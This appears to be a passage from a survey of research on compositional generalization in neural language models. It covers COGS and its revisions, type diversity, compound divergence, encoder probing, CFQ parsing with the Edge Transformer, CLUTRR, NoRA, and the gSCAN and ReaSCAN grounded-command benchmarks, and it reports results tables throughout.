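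Other experiments suggest that the models struggle to generate the output. BART still scored 0% when the input included the correct syntax tree, even though a separate classifier could recover the structure from its encoder. When asked to answer questions such as "What was burned?" with a phrase from the sentence, T5 scored 100% and BART 99%. Yao and Koller caution that a crude rule, such as copying everything to the left of the verb, would be enough to answer these questions. On harder questions, where the answer depended on agreement in tense or number, both models scored between 14% and 37%.

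These results are evidence about what models learn from COGS, not about what a Transformer can compute. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) studies what a Transformer can compute using RASP, a programming language for operations that Transformer layers can carry out. It argues that a Transformer should be able to do a revised version of the task accurately, including the structural cases, and that the difficulty is in learning to do so. If so, the architecture may make the right solution hard to find, but doesn't rule it out.

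### Fairness

A model might also fail because the training data do not determine the right answer. Before COGS, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to check for this in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They imagine a very simple learner that receives the tree structure of each training example and the correct value at every point in the tree. For each operation, it stores which inputs gave which output. A training set is fair if this learner can then do the whole task perfectly.

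One of their examples uses statements of the form "if A, then B". Suppose a learner is trained on "if false, then not true" and stores that "not true" is false. It is also trained on "if true, then false" and stores that this statement is false. It can then combine the two entries to infer that "if true, then not true" is false, without having been trained on that statement. A training set that shows every operation with every possible input is always fair, and in this example four of the eight possible statements are enough.

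In COGS, one operation joins a subject to the rest of the sentence. Simple noun phrases such as "the hedgehog" and "the cake" all have the same kind of logical form, so a new noun in the subject counts as a familiar input. "The cake on the plate" has a different kind of logical form, which the learner has not seen as a subject in training. By this standard, testing the learner on such subjects is unfair, and so are both nesting cases.

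This complaint has some merit. Languages often treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner that finds prepositional phrases only in objects might reasonably conclude that they belong only there. Children hear more varied examples. When Kim and Linzen searched a collection of speech addressed to children, they found 13 declarative sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject and over 100 with one in the object, along with many fragments such as "a disk from a game". They left open whether people would generalize without any such examples.

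Jabbar and colleagues went further in 2025 and argued that the cake case is not a well-posed task. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* summarizes their three main results. Lexical cases became harder when the test word no longer behaved like other words of its class, the cake case became easier when the training data included some of the test sentences, and pretrained language models solved it easily. The last result cannot hold for all pretrained models, because BART and T5 scored 0% in Yao and Koller's tests.

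*Type Diversity*, by Anssi Moisio, Mathias Creutz and Mikko Kurimo, replies that these results show only that the cake case is harder than the lexical cases. It also points out that Geiger and colleagues define a property that is sufficient for fairness but call it a "minimal requirement", as if it were necessary. Its main objection is that people can understand a sentence whose subject is a long clause with a structure they have never met, so we can reasonably expect the same of models.

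The comparison with people shows that a learner can generalize to new structures after rich experience, but not that the experience in COGS is rich enough. An adult reader has met many kinds of complex subject, while a model trained on COGS has met none. Researchers can test whether the training data is rich enough by changing it.

### The notation

In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) looked first at the logical forms. The training data have prepositional phrases only in objects, so the label "nmod" always comes with fairly high variable numbers and never appears in the first statement after the semicolons. The logical form for "The cake on the plate burned" needs "nmod" in that position, with the low number x1. None of the baseline models' answers had this pattern. Changing x1 to x7 throughout a logical form doesn't change its meaning, but exact match counts the change as an error.

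Wu and colleagues therefore changed some training sentences so that the missing numbers and word order appeared without a prepositional phrase in a subject. Moving the object to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended", raised the Transformer's score on the cake case from 0% to 18.6%. Scattering the filler word "um" through some sentences brought it to 20.5%.

They also tried adding participial phrases, such as "painting the spaceship" in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", to both subjects and objects. The score was 24.7% when these phrases had their own label, "acl", in the logical form, and 82.7% when they shared the label "nmod" with prepositional phrases.

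Details of the notation affected other cases too. COGS writes each variable as three tokens, "x", "_" and a number. Deleting the "x" and "_" raised the score from 74% to 92% in the case where names move from subject to object. In the nesting cases, deeper sentences need higher variable numbers than any in training, so the model's vectors for those numbers are still random. Wu and colleagues joined training examples together, which added the higher numbers to the training data without adding deeper nesting, and the model's scores rose above the best published results.

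Their revised test, ReCOGS, includes most of these changes and gives the variables random numbers. "Mia ate a cake" might become

`Mia(3); cake(21); eat(6) AND agent(6, 3) AND theme(6, 21)`

An answer counts as right if it matches the correct one after consistent renaming and reordering. The Transformer still scored only 4.5% on the cake case and a recurrent network scored 13.4%, though both scored nearly 100% on the in-distribution test. Some of the remaining difficulty comes from the random numbers, since both models did better overall on a version of ReCOGS that kept the original numbering. Even so, the notation seems to explain the earlier scores of exactly zero on the cake case better than the low scores that remain.

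Vegner and colleagues cite this work as an example of how the way a dataset is built can hide a model's ability. A model may represent sentences systematically and still fail the test if something prevents it from turning those representations into the correct answer.

### Type diversity

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo offer a different explanation for the gains from participial phrases. When these phrases share the label "nmod", "painting" works like a fourth preposition alongside "in", "on" and "beside". The training data then contains the critical structure in subjects, and only the words differ in the test. With the label "acl", the cake case still requires structural generalization, and they attribute the rise from 0% to 24.7% to the new kind of noun phrase in the training data.

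Wu and colleagues attributed the gain to variable numbers and word order that had been missing from subjects. If they were right, participial phrases in subjects alone should produce the gain. Moisio and colleagues tested this by removing the phrases from objects. The table gives the Transformer's average score on the cake case.

| Participial phrases in training | Label "acl" | Label "nmod" |
|---|---|---|
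| In subjects and objects | 32.0% | 83.8% |
| In subjects only | 0.2% | 81.8% |

With the separate label, the gain disappeared. Moisio and colleagues suggest that the model must be trained on participial phrases in objects, alongside prepositional phrases, to learn that both belong to the same grammatical type and can therefore appear in the same positions. The 32.0% is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points, but it is still far above 0.2%.

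They call the relevant property type diversity, the number of different ways the training data build a given grammatical type. "A cat" and "the mice" are both noun phrases built from a determiner and a noun, while "a cat on a mat" is built differently. Adding more nouns to COGS would therefore not add new kinds of noun phrase, but adding relative clauses would. The idea extends Patel and colleagues' finding that having more verbs in SCAN helps a model use a new verb.

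To test it, Moisio and colleagues added new kinds of phrase to COGS one after another, but never put a prepositional phrase in a subject. They trained 12 models on each version and accepted the parts of the logical form in any order.

| Training data (each row adds to the one above) | Score on the cake case |
|---|---|
| COGS, enlarged with sentences of the same kinds | 1.7% |
| Participial phrases in subjects | 6.2% |
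| Participial phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The additions also made the training set about 60% larger. To control for size, the first row therefore shows the score on a version of COGS with enough extra sentences to match the largest set. Without those sentences the score was 2.1%, so more data of the same kinds did not help. The added verb tenses are another check, because they do not make noun phrases more varied. They raised the score by four points, less than half the standard deviation across runs.

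Part of the gain from the last step may come from the artificial phrases' resemblance to prepositional phrases. They have the form "the dog a2 a deck", where "a2" is a made-up word, and their logical form relates two nouns in the same way as a prepositional phrase's, but under a different label. Adjectives, relative clauses and plurals, which look much less like prepositional phrases, raised the score from 16.8% to 69.3%.

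On this view, lexical cases were easier than structural ones because COGS has far more words of each type than structures. It has about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase. Moisio and colleagues compared words and structures on more equal terms in 120 variants of SCAN. They varied the number of verbs and the number of patterns, such as "opposite", that combine a verb with a direction. In one made-up pattern of this kind, "walk avaa left" means LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN. They also varied the number of higher-level patterns that repeat or reorder three phrases. At each level, they held out one item ("jump", "opposite" or a reordering pattern) from training except for one simple example.

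Models scored about 0% to 3% with little diversity at the relevant level and between 60% and 90% with much more. Scores rose in a similar way for words and structures. Diversity at other levels had a smaller and less consistent effect. Adding 90 verb-and-direction patterns raised the score on "jump" from 3% to 14% when there were only ten extra verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when there were 90 extra verbs, probably because the training set stayed about the same size and contained fewer examples of each item.

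These experiments are better controlled than the ones on COGS, but their structures are simpler. A single word such as "opposite" or "avaa" marks each pattern, so learning a new pattern is much like learning a new word with a complicated meaning. In the cake example, no new word marks the pattern. The word "on" already appears in the training data, and the model has to process the whole phrase in a new position.

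SLOG, published by Li and colleagues in 2023, extends COGS with a wider range of structural cases, including questions and relative clauses. Moisio and colleagues left out three cases that require unseen variable names and one that Transformers already solve. On the rest, the average score rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly because of more varied noun phrases. Scores rose from nearly zero to about 35% for prepositional phrases in subjects and reached about 80% for one case with nested clauses, but rose only from 0% to 1.8% for relative clauses in subjects.

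Notation mattered in SLOG as well. For a question such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the correct logical form has a question mark in the slot for the unknown person, but models often put one in the slot for the jacket too. They did so in 63.2% of answers when the logical form followed the word order of the sentence, but in only 18.1% when it listed the jacket before the roles of "return". Type diversity therefore adds to the explanation by Wu and colleagues without replacing it.

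### How more divergence can help

Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises. Compound divergence measures how much the frequencies of combinations differ between the training and test sets. Moisio and colleagues found the opposite in their SCAN variants, where accuracy rose with compound divergence (correlations between 0.89 and 0.96). They conclude that the measure is too vague to be a general test of how much compositional generalization a split requires.

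Both findings can be true because the two groups changed different things. Keysers and colleagues kept the frequencies of individual parts almost the same in the training and test sets, and increased divergence by moving the test's combinations out of the training set. Moisio and colleagues kept the test set fixed and added new words and structures to the training set, which also raised the divergence of the parts.

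Compound divergence can rise both when training data is added and when it is removed. Suppose a test set consists of two combinations in equal shares, one new and one familiar, and the familiar one makes up half the training data. The compound divergence is 1 − 0.5^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.5. If a researcher adds other kinds of sentence until the familiar combination makes up only 5% of the training data, the divergence rises to about 0.60. The test set is unchanged, and the added sentences may be exactly what the model needs to handle it. If the researcher instead removes the familiar combination from training, the divergence rises to 1 and the model has less data to learn from.

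Compound divergence can therefore predict difficulty well among splits of one dataset that share the same parts, as in CFQ, but it is a poor predictor when the variety of the training data also changes.

### Words and structures from pretraining

COGS depends on controlling what a model has seen before the test. The hedgehog test, for example, is valid only if the model has never seen "hedgehog" as an object, but T5 almost certainly saw it as one during pretraining. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, measured the effect of this exposure by replacing the words that the test depends on. They used character strings absent from the pretraining data in one version and gave each word a new vector in another. T5 did worse in both versions than on the original COGS, so its original score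 had overstated its ability to generalize. Sun and colleagues later confirmed the effect in their own word-replacement experiments.

Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, still generalized better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch, so something more general than English vocabulary must carry over. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse.

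Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, fine-tuned pretrained models with 60 million to 62 billion parameters. Accuracy on out-of-distribution tests generally stayed flat or fell as the models grew, except on CFQ. For COGS, they used a notation without variables, which Wu and colleagues criticize for losing part of the meaning. In that notation, the logical form of "A zebra needs to walk" could also mean that one zebra needs another zebra to walk.

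Seeing varied text in pretraining was evidently not enough for BART and T5 to handle subjects like "the cake on the plate". Both must have read a great many such subjects, along with every common kind of noun phrase, yet Yao and Koller measured 0% for both. In the experiments of Moisio and colleagues, the variety that helped came in sentences paired with logical forms, where the model could also learn how to write those forms.

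## Language tests without a generated answer

BART and T5 may have failed to encode the structure of sentences like "The cake on the plate burned", or they may have encoded it and still produced the wrong logical form. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by reading information out of a model's encoder, and by changing the task so that the model labels words or pairs of words instead of writing an answer. Labelling is associated with much higher scores on CFQ but not on COGS, and models that only label still fail on some new structures.

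### Probing the encoder

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors inside another network. That network's weights stay frozen, so a good score suggests that its vectors already contained the information the probe predicts. Yao and Koller trained two kinds of probe on BART's encoder. One takes the vectors of two words and predicts the role that connects them, such as agent for "slept" and "Emma" in "Emma slept". The other takes the vectors at the two ends of a string of words and predicts whether the string is a phrase and, if so, what kind.

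A probe trained only on COGS's training sentences might fail because the probe itself cannot generalize. Yao and Koller therefore also trained probes on a larger set that included 60% of the out-of-distribution sentences, and tested them on sentences from the rest. As a control, they replaced BART's vectors with random ones. The table shows how often the probe got every label in a sentence right in the cake case.

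| Vectors | Probe's training data | Roles | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART's encoder | includes the test structures | 82% | 85% |
| Random | includes the test structures | 25% | 1% |
| BART's encoder | original COGS training set | 0% | 0% |

Yao and Koller conclude that the encoder captures the structure of the sentence but the decoder does not learn to use it. The probe in the last row complicates this conclusion, because it also scored 0% even though it labels each pair or string of words separately and generates no sequence. A simple classifier that must learn from COGS alone how to use the encoder's vectors therefore has the same difficulty as a decoder that generates text.

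Yao and Koller's question-answering test gives similar evidence. One version of BART generates no text and answers by picking the first and last word of a phrase in the sentence. It scored 100% on the easy questions about the cake case. The harder questions use sentences such as "Oliver said that Noah discovers a boy and slept", where the past tense of "slept" matches "said", so it was Oliver who slept. With "sleeps" it would be Noah. The model trained on three of the four combinations of tense and scored 6% on the fourth. It scored 0% on a second set of questions that used singular and plural in the same way. Both scores were even lower than those of the versions of BART and T5 that write their answers. The model scored 100% on both sets when Yao and Koller let it choose only among phrases in the correct syntax tree.

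### What the model uses

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The probe has its own weights and is trained to find anything that predicts the label, while the decoder may never have been trained to use that information.

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) tested more directly whether a network uses information, by removing it and checking whether the network's answers changed. They trained small encoder-decoder Transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical forms. In training, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test, the phrases modified indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects, as in the cake case.

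They first searched each trained network for a subnetwork that did better on the new structures, by switching some weights off and leaving the others unchanged.

| Position of the phrase | Network | Translation | Logical forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | whole | 47.0% | 55.3% |
| Indirect object | subnetwork | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Subject | whole | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Subject | subnetwork | 57.0% | 12.4% |

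The subnetwork scores suggest that the model's weights already contain much of what it needs to handle indirect objects, and that other weights interfere with it. The scores do not measure generalization from the training set, because the search for subnetworks used sentences with the new structures.

Kumon and Yanaka then used LEACE, which changes the vectors in each layer so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen property better than a constant guess. When they removed all information about phrase boundaries, the subnetworks' scores fell to almost zero. When they removed only the boundaries of phrases that modify indirect objects, the scores for indirect objects fell much less. A model that built the meaning from the structure should have failed completely, so the subnetwork must also have had another way to get the answer. It learned this other method early in training, while its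 use of syntax developed gradually.

Removing information about phrases that modify *direct* objects raised the subnetwork's score on subjects considerably, especially for logical forms. The model seems to have relied too heavily on the one position it had seen in training, much as T5 did on COGS. Kumon and Yanaka also found that adding relative clauses on both direct and indirect objects to the training data raised the whole network's score on indirect objects by about 40 points. This fits Moisio and colleagues' finding that more varied noun phrases help.

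### CFQ as a parsing task

*Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) keeps CFQ's questions and splits but replaces the database query with a dependency parse, which links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "Who produced Inception?", "who" is linked to "produced" as its subject and "Inception" as its object. The parser scores possible links separately, and a standard algorithm combines them into a tree. Exposure bias cannot affect the parser because it does not use its own earlier output as input.

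A program generated CFQ's questions, so Goodwin and colleagues could write a grammar that covers all of them and derive the correct links automatically. They trained Stanza, a parser built on a recurrent network, and counted a question as correct only if every link between content words was correct. Stanza scored 99.9% on a random split and 96.6%, 71.4% and 56.8% on the three maximum-divergence splits. The best query-writing model in the original CFQ study, a Universal Transformer, scored 37.4%, 8.1% and 11.3% on the same three splits.

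The large differences between splits of equal compound divergence come from a few constructions. Leaving out test questions that contain any of five constructions raised the score on the second split to 92.5%. On the third split, leaving out questions with any of seven constructions raised the score to 93.1%, but removed more than half of the questions. Several of the difficult constructions occur in questions such as "Was an art director of Palm County a person?", where "was" comes before two common nouns. The second and third training sets contain none of three closely related constructions of this kind. The first training set contains one of them, and the parser handled the other two about as well as the rest of the test.

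### The Edge Transformer

Stanza uses a recurrent network, so its results don't show how a Transformer would do on the same task. In *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021) tested on that task both ordinary Transformers and a new design meant for relations between words.

An ordinary Transformer has one vector per token. To represent that Ann is Beth's mother, it has to store both the relation and Beth's identity in Ann's vector. The Edge Transformer has a vector x(i, j) for every ordered pair of tokens, including each token paired with itself, so a ten-word sentence has 100 vectors. At the start, x(i, i) holds the word at position i, and every other x(i, j) holds only the distance between the two positions.

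Each layer then updates every pair by looking at the triangles it forms with a third token l. Suppose x(Ann, Beth) and x(Beth, Cara) both represent "mother of". To update x(Ann, Cara), the model considers each possible l, gives Beth a large weight, and combines the two relations into "grandmother of". In symbols:

α(i, l, j) = softmax over l of q(i, l)·k(l, j) / √d

v(i, l, j) = V₁x(i, l) ⊙ V₂x(l, j)

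a(i, j) = W Σ α(i, l, j) v(i, l, j)

The query q(i, l) comes from the first side of the triangle and the key k(l, j) from the second. V₁, V₂ and W are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the value depends on both relations. The sum runs over all l, and the result a(i, j) updates x(i, j). All layers share weights, as in the Universal Transformer. For parsing, the model predicts the label of each link directly from the final x(i, j).

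The number of triangles grows with the cube of the input length, from 1,000 for ten words to a million for a hundred, which is about the longest input that Bergen and colleagues considered practical. Their exact-match scores on the parsing version of CFQ's maximum-divergence splits were:

| Model | First split | Second split | Third split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza's recurrent network | 96.6% | 71.4% | 56.8% |
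| Transformer | 75.3% | 59.3% | 48.0% |
| Universal Transformer | 80.1% | 68.6% | 59.4% |
| Edge Transformer | 97.4% | 89.5% | 89.1% |

The triangles seem to explain only part of this gain. The score on the third split fell from 89.1% to 84.5% when Bergen and colleagues computed the value from just one side of each triangle, and to 37.2% when they gave each layer its own weights.

### Family relations

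The triangles matter more in CLUTRR, a test that Sinha and colleagues published in 2019. Each problem describes a family and asks how two of its members are related, and the answer is a single label. The original problems are short stories, but Bergen and colleagues used a version that presents the facts as a graph, with people as points and relations as labelled links. Models train on problems that require combining two to four relations and are tested on problems that require up to ten, so CLUTRR mainly measures productivity.

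*Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024) compares the Edge Transformer with several other networks, all trained on chains of two to four relations. The paper's own model, EpiGNN, keeps a probability for each possible relation between two people.

| Model | 5 relations | 7 relations | 10 relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiGNN (best version) | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Edge Transformer | 99% | 99% | 92% |
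| LSTM (recurrent network) | 98% | 89% | 78% |
| Graph attention network | 99% | 80% | 68% |
| R-GCN (graph network) | 97% | 60% | 45% |

The weaker models' scores fall on longer chains even though the answer never gets longer, so generating a longer answer cannot be the cause. The same paper suggests that part of the problem is the order in which a network combines relations. For example, to identify someone's father's father's brother's daughter's brother's mother, a network that works from left to right has to represent a distant cousin partway through, a relation that may be missing from its training data. If it first works out that the last person is the father's aunt, it needs only familiar relations. Triangular attention can combine any two neighbouring links first.

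When Bergen and colleagues computed values from one side of the triangle, accuracy on chains of ten fell from 92.1% to 75.2%. The full model's accuracy on these chains fell more, to 58.1%, when it was trained only on chains of two or three relations, even though it had more than twice as many training examples.

The graph version of CLUTRR is now essentially solved. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a small network block that stores one bit per relation for each ordered pair of people and learns how relations combine from two-relation stories. Given the graphs, it solves every problem with five to ten relations. On the text version, frontier reasoning models do better than a language model with this block attached.

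Every CLUTRR problem can be solved by following a single path between two people, a limitation that favours such designs. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoRA, a test built to remove this limitation. In one example, John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. Given that schoolmates are underage and that underage children live with their parents, Mary must live in Rome too. The answer depends on Eve, who is not on any path between Mary and Rome.

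NoRA's training problems need at most two such off-path facts. The Edge Transformer was the best model overall. One version of it scored 90.0% on the in-distribution test but 3.7% on problems that needed three or more off-path facts, again under exact match on a set of labels. Das and colleagues also made a version of NoRA in which every test problem can be assembled from pieces of training problems. Models still struggled with off-path reasoning, so pieces missing from the training data are unlikely to explain the failure.

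### A compositional version of BERT

BERT, an encoder-only language model from 2018, takes ordinary text as input, unlike the graphs in CLUTRR or the lists of facts in NoRA. Few controlled tests suit BERT because most existing ones require a model that generates text, as Huang, Qin and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Equipping Transformer with the Ability of Systematic Compositionality*.

CAT is a modified BERT that builds word meanings from a fixed list of smaller units, such as "family", "spouse" and "female" for "wife". It has a learned vector for each unit. For every word, it selects several units, adds their vectors with different weights, and mixes the result with the word's ordinary vector. During pretraining, it learns which units belong to which word from a dictionary of word meanings.

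CAT did somewhat better than BERT on tests related to composition. One test compares a model's similarity scores for pairs of phrases with human ratings, and the correlation rose from 0.20 with BERT to 0.28 with CAT. For pairs that reverse the same two words, such as "water body" and "body water", it rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. CAT was also more accurate at recognizing that swapped words had changed a sentence's meaning, at 89.3% compared with 88.2% for BERT. It lost less accuracy than BERT when Huang and colleagues trained the models on one kind of text and tested them on another, for example on film reviews from two different collections.

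None of these tests withheld particular combinations from training. Both models were trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, which may have included the test phrases. CAT's dictionary also gave it information that BERT did not have. The results are evidence that CAT represents phrases slightly better than BERT, but not that it generalizes systematically.

### The same architectures with and without a generated answer

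Bergen and colleagues also trained an encoder-decoder version of the Edge Transformer to write CFQ's queries. The table compares average scores on the three maximum-divergence splits. The Transformer's query score comes from the original CFQ study.

| Architecture | Labels links | Writes the query |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 60.9% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 69.4% | 21.3% |
| Edge Transformer | 92.0% | 24.7% |

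The Edge Transformer beats the Universal Transformer by 23 points when the models label links but by only three when they write queries. Better analysis of the question's structure evidently does little to improve the query. Goodwin and colleagues also found little relation between the questions Stanza got wrong and those a query-writing Transformer got wrong.

The ordinary Transformer's error rate falls by about half, from 82% to 39%. Removing generation probably accounts for only part of this drop, because a model that labels links also doesn't have to find the right database terms or express the question's full meaning. Goodwin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did better with shortened queries closer to the wording of the question, so the notation accounts for some of the difference.

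On COGS, the form of the answer made less difference. A Transformer that labelled words and links in a graph of the sentence's meaning scored 78.4% overall, slightly below the 81% that Csordás and colleagues reached with written logical forms. The Edge Transformer scored 87.4% on the graphs. Even with every lexical case right, it must have averaged at least 12% on the three structural cases, where Csordás and colleagues' model scored zero. Its improvement over the first Transformer came with a change of architecture, since both models labelled graphs.

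## gSCAN and ReaSCAN: following commands in a visible grid

In SCAN, a command such as "walk twice" always has the same answer. In gSCAN (grounded SCAN), the answer also depends on a scene, a small grid containing coloured shapes. The model still writes a list of actions, so an exact-match score depends on the model reading the grid, finding the object the command describes, and writing the actions correctly. Transformers have become good at finding objects from new descriptions, but they mostly fail when the answer needs a new combination of actions.

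### The grid and the commands

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduces gSCAN, which uses a six-by-six grid containing an agent and several circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. The model's input lists the colour, shape and size of the object in each cell, so the model does not have to recognize objects in a picture.

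A command consists of a verb ("walk to", "push" or "pull"), a description of an object and sometimes an adverb. Suppose the agent faces east, a small red circle is two cells to the east, and the command is "walk to the small red circle hesitantly". "Hesitantly" means pausing after each step, so the answer is WALK STAY WALK STAY. "Cautiously" means looking both ways before each step, so LTURN RTURN RTURN LTURN comes before every WALK.

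Size words are relative, so a circle of size 2 is small next to a circle of size 3 and big next to one of size 1. Whenever a command mentions size, the grid therefore includes a similar object of another size. Size also determines weight. Objects of size 3 or 4 are heavy, and the agent must push or pull them twice to move them one cell.

Splits A to H share a training set of 367,933 examples, and the length split has its own. The table compares Ruis and colleagues' recurrent network with a Transformer from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021).

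| Split | Held out of training | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing (in-distribution test) | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| B | yellow squares described by colour and shape | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| C | red squares as the target | 23.5% | 99.3% |
| D | targets south-west of the agent | 0% | 0% |
| E | circles of size 2 described as "small" | 35.0% | 99.0% |
| F | pushing squares of size 3 | 92.5% | 99.9% |
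| G | "cautiously", except for one example | 0% | 0% |
| H | "pull" with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 22.2% |
| I | answers with more than 15 actions | 2.1% | – |

In B, yellow squares are the target in 16,725 training examples, but the commands always refer to them as "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". In C, red squares appear in training only as background objects.

Partial scores on these splits can come from guessing. On split E, the recurrent network scored 53% when the command gave the circle's colour as well as its size. In such cases the grid always contains two circles of the right colour, so a network that ignored "small" and guessed between them would be right half the time.

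### Attention between command and scene

Qiu and colleagues' Transformer processes the command and the grid in two parallel streams. In each encoder layer, the words attend to the grid cells and the cells attend to the words. Earlier models had attention only from the command to the grid. When Qiu and colleagues removed the attention between the streams, scores fell to 31% on split B, 32% on C and 43% on E, but stayed above 96% on splits A and F.

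The Transformer needed a lot of data for such a simple world. Its scores on most splits dropped considerably with less than about 40% of the training examples.

To find out what went wrong on splits D, G and H, Qiu and colleagues checked where the agent ended up. It ended in the right cell in 98% of cases on G and 88% on H, so it usually found the object but did not move in the right manner. On D it never reached the right cell, though it often reached the right row or column.

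Split D is difficult because the model has seen all the necessary moves in training, but never three left turns arranged in the way D requires. The agent starts facing east and, in the training data, always travels horizontally first. To reach a cell to the north-west, it turns left twice, walks, turns right and walks. To reach a cell to the south-west, it must make the last turn left instead of right.

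Since these failures had little to do with the scene, Qiu and colleagues wrote a harder set of commands that describe the target by its position, such as "a blue square north of a red circle". Their model scored 95% on the in-distribution test, but 50% when yellow squares were targets for the first time, and 59% and 50% on two new relative positions, north and south-west. The attention between the streams helped the model combine colours and shapes but made it worse at combining directions. Removing it lowered the score on yellow squares to 11% and raised the scores on the new positions to 86% and 87%.

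### What ReaSCAN changed

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) argued in *ReaSCAN* that gSCAN barely tests whether a model understands sentence structure. The words of "walk to the red square cautiously" can come in any order and still identify the same actions. Many descriptions also contain more information than the model needs. In split B, only 62.7% of test examples require both "yellow" and "square" to pick out the target. In the rest, one of the two words is enough, for instance because the grid contains no other square.

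This objection applies more to the middling scores on split B than to the high ones, because a model that ignored colour could solve some of the examples but could not reach 99.9%.

ReaSCAN adds relative clauses, as in "walk to the red square that is in the same column as a green circle and in the same row as a blue cylinder". The other objects in the grid are chosen so that a model that misreads the command is likely to pick the wrong target. One red square might satisfy only the first condition. Another might share a row with a blue *circle* and a column with a green *cylinder*, so a model that confused which colour goes with which shape could pick it.

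These distractors lowered accuracy even without held-out combinations. On commands with two clauses, a recurrent network scored 90% with random distractors and 53% with those Wu and colleagues had carefully chosen.

Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) then showed in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* that a fairly simple Transformer does well on most of ReaSCAN. Their model, GroCoT, changes Qiu and colleagues' Transformer in three ways. It treats each grid cell as a token with its row and column attached. It adds layers in which words attend only to words and cells only to cells. It also corrects a flaw in how ReaSCAN encodes the boxes it places around some objects. When an object stood in the top left corner of a box, ReaSCAN added the object's vector to the box's, so a model could not tell which colour and size belonged to which.

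| Split | Held out of training | Recurrent network | Qiu and colleagues' Transformer | GroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | "yellow square" in commands | 50.4% | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| A2 | red squares as targets | 14.7% | 58.9% | 93.1% |
| A3 | "small cylinder" in commands | 51.0% | 93.3% | 98.9% |
| B1 | a small red circle and a big blue square in one command | 52.2% | 79.8% | 93.9% |
| B2 | "same size as" and "inside of" in one command | 39.4% | 59.3% | 86.0% |
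| C1 | a third clause joined by "and" | 49.7% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| C2 | a clause inside another clause | 25.7% | 25.5% | 27.3% |

Correcting the flaw raised GroCoT's score on B2 from 72.7% to 86.0%. Some of the earlier errors on this split therefore came from ambiguous input, although a reader who saw only the score would have concluded that the models could not combine two relations.

GroCoT also scored at least 96.5% on every split of Qiu and colleagues' position commands. Its design is not essential to these results, since a version with ordinary self-attention over words and cells together averaged 80.8% on ReaSCAN, compared with 82.2% for the full model.

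### Finding the target

Sikarwar and colleagues tested whether GroCoT's remaining errors came from finding the target or from writing the actions. They numbered the grid's 36 cells and added the target cell's number to each command, in both training and testing. GroCoT then scored 99.9% on every ReaSCAN split, including C1 and C2, so nearly all its earlier errors there must have come from choosing the wrong object.

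They also trained a linear probe to predict the target cell from GroCoT's frozen encoder. On average, the probe also failed in 88% of the cases where the full model failed. This is weaker evidence, because the probe itself may have failed to generalize, as Yao and Koller's probes did when trained only on COGS.

Giving GroCoT the target's cell number did not help with D, G and H, the only gSCAN splits where it had failed substantially. It still scored 0% on D and G and 23% on H. Sikarwar and colleagues conclude that finding the target is the main challenge on most gSCAN splits as well, but GroCoT had already scored at least 99.8% on B, C, E and F without the number.

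Results differ between the two datasets because they test different things. Wu and colleagues did not test gSCAN's splits for new directions, new adverbs and longer answers. The ReaSCAN splits in the table require new combinations in the command or the scene, but the actions follow familiar patterns.

Sikarwar and colleagues also tested a smaller task, RefEx, in which the model takes no actions and only has to pick the cell that matches a description. A Transformer with a single attention layer and a single attention head scored 100% on held-out combinations of colour and shape. It did so even when the description included a relative size, although the researchers had to adjust the training data first for one kind of held-out combination.

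They could also work out how the network does this. For a description such as "red cylinder", the score of grid cell i is approximately

L(i) ≈ 2 + Σ α(i, j) s(j)

The sum runs over the words j of the description, where α(i, j) is the attention weight from the cell to the word and s(j) is the amount the word adds to the score. Their product is large if the object in the cell has the property the word names, and small otherwise. For "red cylinder", a red cylinder gets two large terms, a red circle or blue cylinder gets one, and a green square gets none. Because "red" and "cylinder" contribute separately, the network can identify a red cylinder without having seen one as a target. Descriptions that relate two objects require another step, and accuracy on these rose from 31.9% with one layer to 99.4% with two.

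### The unfair depth split

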